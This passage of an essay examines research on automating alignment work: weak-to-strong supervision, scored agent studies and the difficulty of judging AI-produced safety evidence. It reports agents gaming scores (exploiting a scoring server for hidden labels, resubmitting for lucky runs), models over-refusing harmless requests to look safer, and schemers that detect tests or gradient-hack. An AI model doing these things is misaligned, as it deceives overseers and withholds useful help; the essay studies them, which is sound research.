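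Kwa and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length, but they assumed that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling after that. Messier tasks tend to be longer, so if Kwa and colleagues misestimated the effect of length, some of the error could look like an effect of messiness. The penalty of 8 percentage points per point of messiness might therefore be too high or too low.

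A task's measured length depends on how well the person doing it knows the code. METR compared its own staff with skilled contractors on issues from METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue involved adding simple comments to ten files. It took a contractor over an hour and a half, but someone who knew the code took less than five minutes because they already knew most of what the issue left out. AI models failed it in all 30 attempts.

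Familiarity may have the opposite effect on the missing-fact questions. Many of them come from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. If a model saw the original problem during training, it could fill in the deleted number from memory without noticing that it was gone, a mistake that someone relying on the text alone would not make.

The best way to separate these factors is to change one and keep the rest the same. Kwa and colleagues did this with a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents. They replaced the informative folder and file names with meaningless ones and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. With less structure, the task took people 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", while the file was called the "ARA report". When o1 searched for the exact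 name and found nothing, it often guessed the answer. Without a name to search for, it looked through the documents more broadly and found the report more often.

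## Alignment questions turned into scored tasks for AI researchers

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents two research questions without a score, and human experts rejected both papers. In April and August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and its Fellows Program published two studies in which agents worked on alignment questions with a score and beat the human baselines. How much credit the agents deserve for that depends on how each question got its score.

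### From human supervision to a number

Developers train current models partly on human judgments of their answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) asks what happens when people can't, for instance because a model has written a million lines of complicated code. In that form, the question fails Simon's first condition, because people who can't reliably judge the model's work have no test for whether a way of supervising it has succeeded.

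Burns and colleagues used a small, weak language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger, stronger one in place of the superhuman system. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. If the strong model only learns to copy its supervisor, it will do no better. But it may already have learned enough about the task to infer the intended labels, and then it can outperform its supervisor.

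Jan Leike narrows the problem in a similar way in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He starts with supervising an agent smarter than us, then moves to supervising agents on hard tasks, and finally to yes-or-no questions whose correct answers we usually don't have.

In the experiment, unlike in the situation it stands for, researchers do have the correct answers. They can therefore measure the accuracy of the weak supervisor (w), of the strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels (s), and of the same strong model trained on correct labels (c, the ceiling). The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

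PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 60 + 0.23 × 20 = 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%. Each percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05. If the gap were only 5 points, each would change it by 0.2 and small measurement errors would obscure the result, so researchers need two models that differ a lot in accuracy.

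GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

The substitute problem differs from the original in ways that could inflate PGR. A future system trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes. Today's large models have not been trained in this way to imitate small ones. They have also been trained on plenty of text by people who can do the tested tasks, but there may be no such text about superhuman tasks. PGR therefore relates to the original question much as approximate chess relates to chess.

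### Nine agents and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The student had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Its PGR was measured on test examples whose labels the agents never saw, including some from datasets unlike the training data.

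Two of the human authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the problem. Each had an isolated computing environment, a forum and code store shared with the others, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

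The comparison is uneven because the humans were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones, and the agents had far more hours. If two people worked eight hours a day for seven days, their 112 hours would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that the August study paid its human researchers. On these assumptions, the agents got a much better result for about the same money.

One of their simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the examples the weak teacher is most confident about and then on all of them. Another, which the human authors describe as "alien", scored 0.75. It checks how well each weak label fits the patterns in the student's internal representations, keeps the half of the examples that fit best and trains the student on those.

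The agents did best when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had also prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing ideas to analysing results. The agents did worse with this sequence because it pushed them into full experiments before they had checked the assumptions behind an idea, whereas without it they ran small tests first.

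The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test examples. Applying the methods to new kinds of data is a better check. Anthropic's post about the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code, apparently because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which are much weaker on code.

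The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they measured Sonnet's preferences too crudely. Wen and colleagues identify the idea as a method that had scored 0.78, so the top scorer may never have been tested in production, although Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that the winning method failed in production. One failed attempt with a lower-scoring method is weak evidence either way, though it fits the agents' tendency to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

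The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On code, agents could run the programs to see whether they worked. Others retrained a model repeatedly and kept the version that happened to score best, or used the scoring server to recover hidden labels. None of the human authors had predicted these tricks, and patching the environment led to new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries it describes. The researchers ran the main search on the chat data because it was the hardest to exploit, and kept maths and code for the transfer tests.

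In terms of Simon's six conditions, the work divides up as follows.

| Condition | What people supplied in advance | What the AI researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for solutions | PGR, the hidden labels and the scoring server | Nothing |
| 2. Space of states | The two models, the datasets and the form of a submission | Candidate methods, written as code and notes |
| 3. Moves | Tools for training models, earlier methods and vague starting points | New training methods and experiments |
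| 4. Room for new knowledge | A forum and a code store | Findings, including shortcuts nobody had foreseen |
| 5. Effects in the world | An environment in which agents could run a method and see what it did | Small experiments to check assumptions |
| 6. Practicability | Models small enough to train in under two hours | Decisions about which ideas deserved a full run |

The entry for effects in the world covers only effects involving the two Qwen models. The set-up does not represent how a method would affect people who supervise a smarter system.

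### Ten failures with benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) covered a broader set of problems in the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards).

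For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They scored a trained model on each benchmark with a formula of the same form as PGR:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Each benchmark measures the share of the gap a method closes between the baseline, which is the score before the new training, and a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 60% on a second and none on a third, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is zero. So an agent can't make up for making no progress on one benchmark by excelling on another.

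Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a literature survey compiled by other agents, proposed methods, and saw how each one scored. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. It could not use benchmark data or learn from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected it if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

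On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the selected methods with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. The methods made models safer for almost every failure and conversation length.

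The gains varied a lot. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks, while the best for sycophancy closed about 26%. Benchmark and audit results could also differ. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer. In one set of audits, the winning deception method lowered the score from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way to the best possible score, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the winning method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way.

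The human baseline came from 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had each published on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities.

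Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. There were also about four human ideas per failure, compared with roughly 150 AI methods, and the best of 150 noisy scores will tend to overstate how good the method is. For deception, the best human and AI methods were similar. Both trained the model to give the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. A person who had seen the first results might have added something similar.

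In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial is closer to the case that interests developers, where current models help align stronger ones. But the score covers only the ten failures, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

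The researchers also looked for cheating in 1,601 attempts and found it in 39, mostly agents resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The division of labour was similar to that in the April study.

| Condition | What people supplied in advance | What the AI researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for solutions | Checked benchmarks, a scoring formula, limits on side effects and instructions for the audits | Nothing, though other AI models graded some answers |
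| 2. Space of states | A target model for each failure, with trained weights as the form of a submission | Written descriptions of candidate methods |
| 3. Moves | Rules about data and about help from stronger models | Training objectives and training data |
| 4. Room for new knowledge | A forum, a leaderboard and a memory file | A literature survey, which agents extended as they worked |
| 5. Effects in the world | Actual training runs and a separate evaluator | Arguments for why a method should work |
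| 6. Practicability | A 30-minute limit for training and quick benchmarks | A ranking of ideas before each run |

### What "well-characterized" requires

The blog version of the August study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which drops the condition that the failures be "well-characterized", although the abstract keeps it. The blog version describes fixes as judged by "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The paper describes them as judged by pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations instead of open-ended human judgment. The paper's wording is more accurate, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

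Before an agent started, the researchers made sure that the benchmark score was meaningful and could go up. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the benchmark provoked the behaviour in question. They also checked that it differed from the others and ran quickly enough. They then looked for a model with room to improve. A model that scored below 0.05 might lack the ability the benchmark needed, and one that scored above 0.9 had too little left to fix.

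The researchers had also decided what counted as the same failure. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different failures, and a fix for one may not help the other. All the deception benchmarks, including the one held back, concern lying under pressure. Success on the held-out data therefore shows only that the fix works in new situations of the same kind, not that it covers deception in general.

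Methods developed on a single benchmark worked poorly on others. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on a single prompt injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). The agents never saw the test examples, so they couldn't have memorized them. Their method worked for one style of attack. Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, all raised their scores on it, but their winning methods barely changed the average on benchmarks they hadn't worked on. The researchers say it is hard to predict which benchmarks will lead to general improvements without running the experiment, and they recommend using as many as possible.

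People also have to anticipate side effects. A model can look safer just by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues combined ten kinds of bad behaviour into one score and rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The best version to pass scored 21.6, while another scored 48.0 but refused too much. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the refusal check, the agents would have delivered a higher-scoring but less useful model.

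The check on general abilities was looser. In the main runs, the models' scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check used so few test questions that it could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points, so all the winning methods passed. According to the paper, the methods "largely" preserve general abilities, but the blog version omits that qualification when describing the same results.

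A failure is well-characterized if someone has noticed it, described it narrowly, built several tests for it, and worked out how a solver might pass those tests in an unwelcome way. It also helps if the failure is frequent and appears quickly. In 48 hours, an agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one trial of a failure that takes two days to appear. New or rare failures may have no benchmark, so agents have no score to raise.

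### Who supplied the structure

On one reading of these studies, stronger solvers made alignment questions well-structured. Two people spent a week on a problem and recovered less than a quarter of the gap, while the agents recovered nearly all of it. On another reading, the questions were already well-structured when the agents got them, because people had chosen the metrics.

The history of PGR supports the second reading. Burns and colleagues defined it in 2023, and it was just as definite a test for them as for Claude Opus 4.6. They too compared their methods with the correct labels many times as they worked, and they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks to avoid fooling themselves. Claude was much better at the problem than the human researchers, but that is a difference in ability. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to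 automation", because the problem has a single, objective measure of success.

A comparison with Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggests the same thing. The agents in both that experiment and the August study ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Agents built on this model beat experienced researchers' first ideas when they had benchmarks to aim at, but produced the two rejected papers when they had an open question. The tools and topics also differed, as did the standard of success. No conference reviewer judged the August study's methods as contributions to knowledge, and some of them might have fared badly under such a review.

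The first reading fits better for the conditions other than the test. Within the limits that people had set, the agents decided what to try, what to check first and when to change course. More guidance often didn't help, and a fixed workflow made the agents in the April study perform worse. In the August study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents no longer needed an experienced researcher to turn "reduce sycophancy on these benchmarks" into a plan. They may still have needed human ideas, since all of them could read the published literature. Neither study tested a much weaker model without guidance, so we can't tell how much of this independence is new.

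Computing power also contributed. A person could train and score 150 methods for one failure, but few would have the patience, and few employers would pay $150 an hour for it. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors. This makes a broad search practical, which is part of Simon's sixth condition.

In both studies, people changed the problem and the criterion, and the agents then applied more knowledge and computing power to the new problem. The second reading is therefore right about the most important step, which was turning the question "how could people supervise a system smarter than they are?" into a fraction with three measurable terms. Human researchers did that two years before these agents existed. To support the first reading fully, an AI researcher would have to start from the original question and devise a measure that people had good reason to accept.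 Perhaps current models could do this, but neither study tested it.

Stronger solvers also created work for the people supplying the structure. The maths and code tests worked for judging human methods, but the agents found so many shortcuts that the researchers couldn't use those tests for the main search. Chen and colleagues add that benchmarks need to be curated again for more capable models, because the tasks become too easy. This is the problem of criteria that fail under stronger search, and here people had to repair the criteria.

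### Evaluation design as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. They want metrics that agents can keep improving for a long time without overfitting, which means learning the quirks of a test instead of what it is meant to measure. Anthropic says more cautiously that evaluation "could become" the core bottleneck. The August study proposes that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

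Both studies show that proposing and testing methods has become easy when a good score exists. They provide less evidence about how hard it is to create such a score. Each began with datasets and benchmarks that other researchers had built over several years, and neither measured how long it would take to build a comparable set for a new failure or tested whether agents could build one themselves. If agents can, designing evaluations might not remain a bottleneck for long.

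Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would generate a realistic test for a newly discovered failure from a few examples. This would automate much of the labour, but someone would still have to recognize that the examples are failures and that the test measures that failure. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that many experiments probably don't measure what the researchers believe they do, and that finding out which ones takes conceptual work. A researcher may rely on an assumption without knowing it. A higher score on the same test won't reveal the assumption, and could make the researcher more confident in it.

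Anthropic describes TASTE, a benchmark that tries to test judgment by comparing a model's choices between research proposals with those of experienced AI safety researchers. Experts often disagree about proposals, so the benchmark uses cases where they agree and treats their shared view as the correct answer. This applies Reitman's definition of a well-defined problem and has the same weakness, because experts can agree and be wrong. TASTE also leaves out proposals that divide the experts, where good judgment would be most useful. A model that does well on it has learned to predict expert consensus, which would help filter out poor proposals but is less useful for recognizing a good idea that most experts would dismiss.

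### From crisp problems to fuzzier ones

The choice of weak-to-strong supervision for the April study had a second purpose. In a post on X about the study, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. He said his team gave the agents this problem for that reason, since progress on it would let them work on fuzzier ones, "where humans can only provide weak supervision".

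Anthropic describes how solving a crisp problem might help give structure to others. If agents found a way to train a strong model on weak labels that succeeded in many domains, researchers could use it to train a model on human judgments of fuzzy work, such as how well someone has scoped a research project, even though those judgments are often wrong. If the model learned what people were trying to assess without copying their mistakes, it could supply the score that such work lacks.

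This plan relies on the methods transferring from problems with correct labels to problems without them, and the transfer results so far are mixed. The best method kept most of its effectiveness on maths and about half on code, and the one attempt at production scale had no clear effect. Moving to judging research plans is a bigger change than any of these. Nobody can calculate PGR for that task, because the formula includes a ceiling that can't be measured without correct labels.

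Without those labels, researchers could see how often the student disagrees with its weak teacher, but not which of them is right. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the student gives a different answer on 30% of them. The student's accuracy could then be anywhere from 30% (60 − 30), if it is wrong every time they differ, to 90% (60 + 30), if it is right every time.

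Burns and colleagues suggest properties that researchers could check for without knowing the correct answers. For example, the student's judgments should stay consistent when a question is rephrased, and eliciting them shouldn't require changing the model very much. Such checks would catch a student that was guessing, but not one that had learned to consistently prefer research plans that merely sound rigorous.

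## Alignment questions limited by what humans can judge

When an AI researcher answers an alignment question, people still have to decide whether to rely on the answer. That decision can be an ill-structured problem even if the AI's problem is well-structured. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would radiate away, to work out whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The army officers responsible for the test had to take the result on the physicists' word, so they had to judge the physicists' competence and honesty, which the equations didn't help them do.

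A commenter uses this example in a discussion of *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that Charlie Griffin wrote in April 2026 for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. The commenter suggests that governments and heads of AI companies may end up in the officers' position if the people who understand an alignment argument can't make it clear to them. If an AI does the research, the human scientists may be in that position too. A more capable AI researcher brings more knowledge and computing power, but the people judging its work may have no more knowledge or time than before.

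### A decision about the next system

Bowkis and colleagues build their argument around one such judgement. They imagine a company that produces a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1. Their research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. By "scheming" they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, so an agent that sometimes cheats on a coding test isn't necessarily a schemer. The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

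A good assessment both shows that the risk is low and is calibrated. If an assessor is calibrated, about one in a hundred of the systems she gives a 1% chance of scheming will scheme. But nobody will have hundreds of systems to check her against. Suppose she says 1% for each of ten systems, and none of them schemes. The chance of this is 90% if the true risk is 1% each time (0.99¹⁰) and 35% if it is 10% (0.9¹⁰), so this result favours the lower figure by only 2.6 to 1. We would also need to know that none of the ten had schemed, and a competent schemer would hide its scheming.

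Bowkis and colleagues focus on a case in which the assessment looks convincing but is wrong, even though no agent is scheming to sabotage the research. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could already be a schemer and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the researchers would at least know that they had failed.

### Proxies

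Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable system would do something terrible if it had the chance. Researchers use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave. Even if these measurements are accurate, someone has to judge what they imply about Agent N+1.

Suppose a probe catches 95% of the lies told by a model organism. If the next system's lies resemble those, it will catch 95% of them too. If they don't, perhaps it will catch 20%. An assessor who thinks the two cases are equally likely should expect it to catch 57.5%, while one who is 90% sure of the resemblance should expect 87.5%. Running the experiment a thousand more times would make the 95% estimate more precise, but the assessors still wouldn't know which of them is right about the resemblance.

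Research on making AI more capable depends less on such judgements, because developers can usually measure what they want to improve. In alignment, even tasks that look well defined require judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argues that such decisions are made throughout the workflow, so reviewers can't isolate and check them.

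Human judgement is systematically flawed on hard-to-supervise tasks. If each of 101 reviewers independently has a 60% chance of judging a paper correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but adding reviewers doesn't help if they all share a mistaken idea. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Science has often recovered from bad judgement in this way, more reliably in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. But an error that takes decades to correct is much more dangerous if a company deploys an AI system in the meantime.

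### Ten studies that share an assumption

Even a set of correct papers can lead to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the ten pieces of evidence are independent, scheming is very unlikely. But all ten papers might assume the "persona selection model", a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

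Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose each favourable result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. Ten independent results then favour "safe" by 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. Now suppose all ten studies depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they come out favourable whether or not the system is safe. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that a safe system always gives a favourable result. An unsafe one then does so a third of the time when the assumption is true, and its chance of ten favourable results is

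0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100015.

For a safe system the chance is 1, so the evidence favours "safe" by only about 10 to 1.

| Favourable studies | Odds for "safe" if independent | Odds for "safe" with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 |

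The odds never exceed 10 to 1, however many studies of this kind Agent N produces. If the assessors first thought "safe" and "unsafe" were equally likely, they should now put the risk at 1 in 11. If they wrongly treat the ten studies as independent, they will put it at 1 in 59,050.

Even 10 to 1 is too high. If a safe system gives a favourable result only 90% of the time when the assumption is true, the odds fall to about 4 to 1. Ten favourable results in a row would then be unusual even for a safe system, so a perfect record is partly evidence that the studies aren't working.

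An assessor who knows about the shared assumption can do much better than order more studies that depend on it. In the simpler version of the example, one favourable study that doesn't depend on the assumption would triple the odds to 30 to 1. Research that cut the chance of the assumption being false from 10% to 1% would raise the odds to about 100 to 1. But an assessor has no reason to order either without knowing about the assumption.

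Some shared assumptions are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others are harder to find because they come from the agents' common training, from biases that all the human reviewers have, or from concepts that the whole field uses. Comparing papers two at a time can also miss a dependence among three. Suppose we toss two fair coins and record each result and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Checking every group of three papers would take far more comparisons, since a thousand papers contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

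The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns "gradient hacking", influencing its own training to steer the outcome. Every paper that assumed this was impossible would then fail at the same time.

Assessors may try to guard against overconfidence by discounting AI research. Suppose they count each paper as 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Ten papers then give 58 to 1, which is still too high, and twenty give over 3,300 to 1. Discounting each paper only delays the overconfidence. Assessors could prevent it by limiting how much the whole collection can count, but then most of the research would add nothing, and the conclusion would depend mainly on what they believed beforehand.

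A stronger AI researcher might be much better than people at finding shared assumptions, and combining the papers could then become a well-structured problem for it. People could examine each assumption it pointed out, but checking that it had left none out would be much harder.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research also contains errors, but Bowkis and colleagues think errors in research done by AI will probably be harder to find, partly because training on human feedback mainly removes the errors that people notice. If reviewers caught 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, for example, a subtle error would be nine times as likely as an obvious one to be missed.

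| Draft | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| AI, with fewer obvious errors | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| AI, with fewer obvious and more subtle errors | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Removing obvious errors improves the final paper, as the second row shows, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The AI paper ends up worse than the human one only if it also has more subtle errors. But reviewers would find little to correct in either AI draft, and might conclude that both were much better than the human draft.

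Subtle errors might become more common because AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, and a reviewer who reads only the results wouldn't see it. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from very slight clues, so wording that looks innocent to people could reveal to a model that it is being tested.

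Agents also produce research faster than people can read it, which pressures reviewers to hurry. Eventually an agent may rely on concepts that no human can understand. And if agents design their own measures of progress, as people designed PGR, a flaw in one measure will affect all the work that tries to raise scores on it.

These are mostly arguments about what could happen. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch, and they claim only that, after review, AI research could contain more errors than human research. They propose testing this by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to help find them. This test would show which kinds of error escape review, although errors an agent hides on purpose may differ from those it makes by accident.

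### A more capable successor

Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the system to be aligned changes whenever the researcher does. Once Agent N has helped to align Agent N+1, the company has a better researcher, but the next problem is to align Agent N+2. Chess, by contrast, stays the same when a player improves, and an endgame table that is correct today will still be correct in a century.

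The hope is that each step will be small enough for one agent to manage the next. But humans also have to judge the research, and they don't improve at the same rate, so the agents could move further and further beyond their human judges even if the gap between successive agents stays constant. In the early stages, people set the goals and assemble the safety assessment. Later they act more like a funding body, judging the results of work they didn't do and may not fully understand.

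More capable agents can also misbehave in more ways, so assessors have more to rule out. Researchers can currently test their methods on models that often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. A method that works on these models may fail on one that does neither. If a company will use Agent N+1 for research, assessors must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

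Small risks add up over a series like this. If each assessment correctly puts the risk at 1%, the chance that at least one of ten agents is a schemer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A schemer would then help assess its successor, making later estimates unreliable.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

Giving a system power and seeing what happens would be a very direct test of whether it is safe. Griffin argues that alignment is difficult to automate because tests like this are unsafe. He describes a trade-off between how directly a test measures what we care about and how safe the test is. Giving a new drug to patients is informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in a person.

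For work that aims at economic value, the trade-off is often manageable. A developer could train an AI to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, and then a company. Each step measures economic success more directly and risks more money, but the developer can survive some losses and learn from them. Even a fuzzy task, such as writing a good document on company culture, may eventually affect profits, and an idea for making models more capable eventually affects benchmark scores. But nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust its training.

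Danger can make a test impractical, much as a lack of computing power can. But more computing power makes a long calculation feasible, whereas testing AI systems generally becomes more dangerous as they become more capable.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies only that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields. Other fields do manage without their most direct tests. Engineers don't learn to build nuclear reactors by causing meltdowns, because they can test the parts separately and use physics to predict how the parts will behave together. But a scheming AI, unlike a reactor, might behave differently because it is being tested, and there is no theory of AI systems as reliable as the physics of reactors.

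Griffin thinks much depends on whether lessons from current models will apply to superhuman ones, and whether capabilities will grow smoothly. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on one should be better evidence about the next. But even a small gain in capability could let a schemer recognize a test.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of evaluation

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is unusually hard to evaluate but thinks a lot of it isn't. He sorts research by how people judge it.

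| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They check whether a definite score improved | Reducing a model's rate of sycophancy |
| Normal science | They ask whether an explanation fits the data and predicts new results, or whether the mathematics is correct | Experiments with model organisms |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Overall strategies and safety cases |

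The categories depend on how people can judge the research, not on what kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because people could test its predictions.

People have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research. Companies will also want AI to do biology and physics, so they have a commercial reason to solve similar evaluation problems, but they may solve them too late to help with alignment.

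He then proposes using automated empirical research to improve how we evaluate everything else. AI researchers could run large numbers of experiments on ways to help people judge difficult work, and study how a model's behaviour on tasks people can check relates to its behaviour on tasks they can't. This would support what he calls process-focused evaluation, which examines the process that produced a piece of work instead of the work itself. For example, a reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider who wrote it. We often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest research, but we have less such evidence about an AI.

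The overall safety assessment would still be difficult under this proposal. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He thinks people may be able to do this without much AI help for an early target, an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. To confirm this, researchers would need evidence that people can combine a very large body of AI research without missing the assumptions its parts share. If people do need help, experiments would have to show that the help improves their judgement on conceptual questions. Carlsmith acknowledges that the right answers to such questions are hard to establish.

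### Leike's smaller target

Leike also argues that people don't need to solve the whole problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that the goal is to build a model that is as good as humans at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. Human researchers should be able to understand its work, because this is their own field. If they could eventually have worked out how to align superintelligence, such a model could too. He gave a related reason for optimism in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating an answer is easier than producing one.

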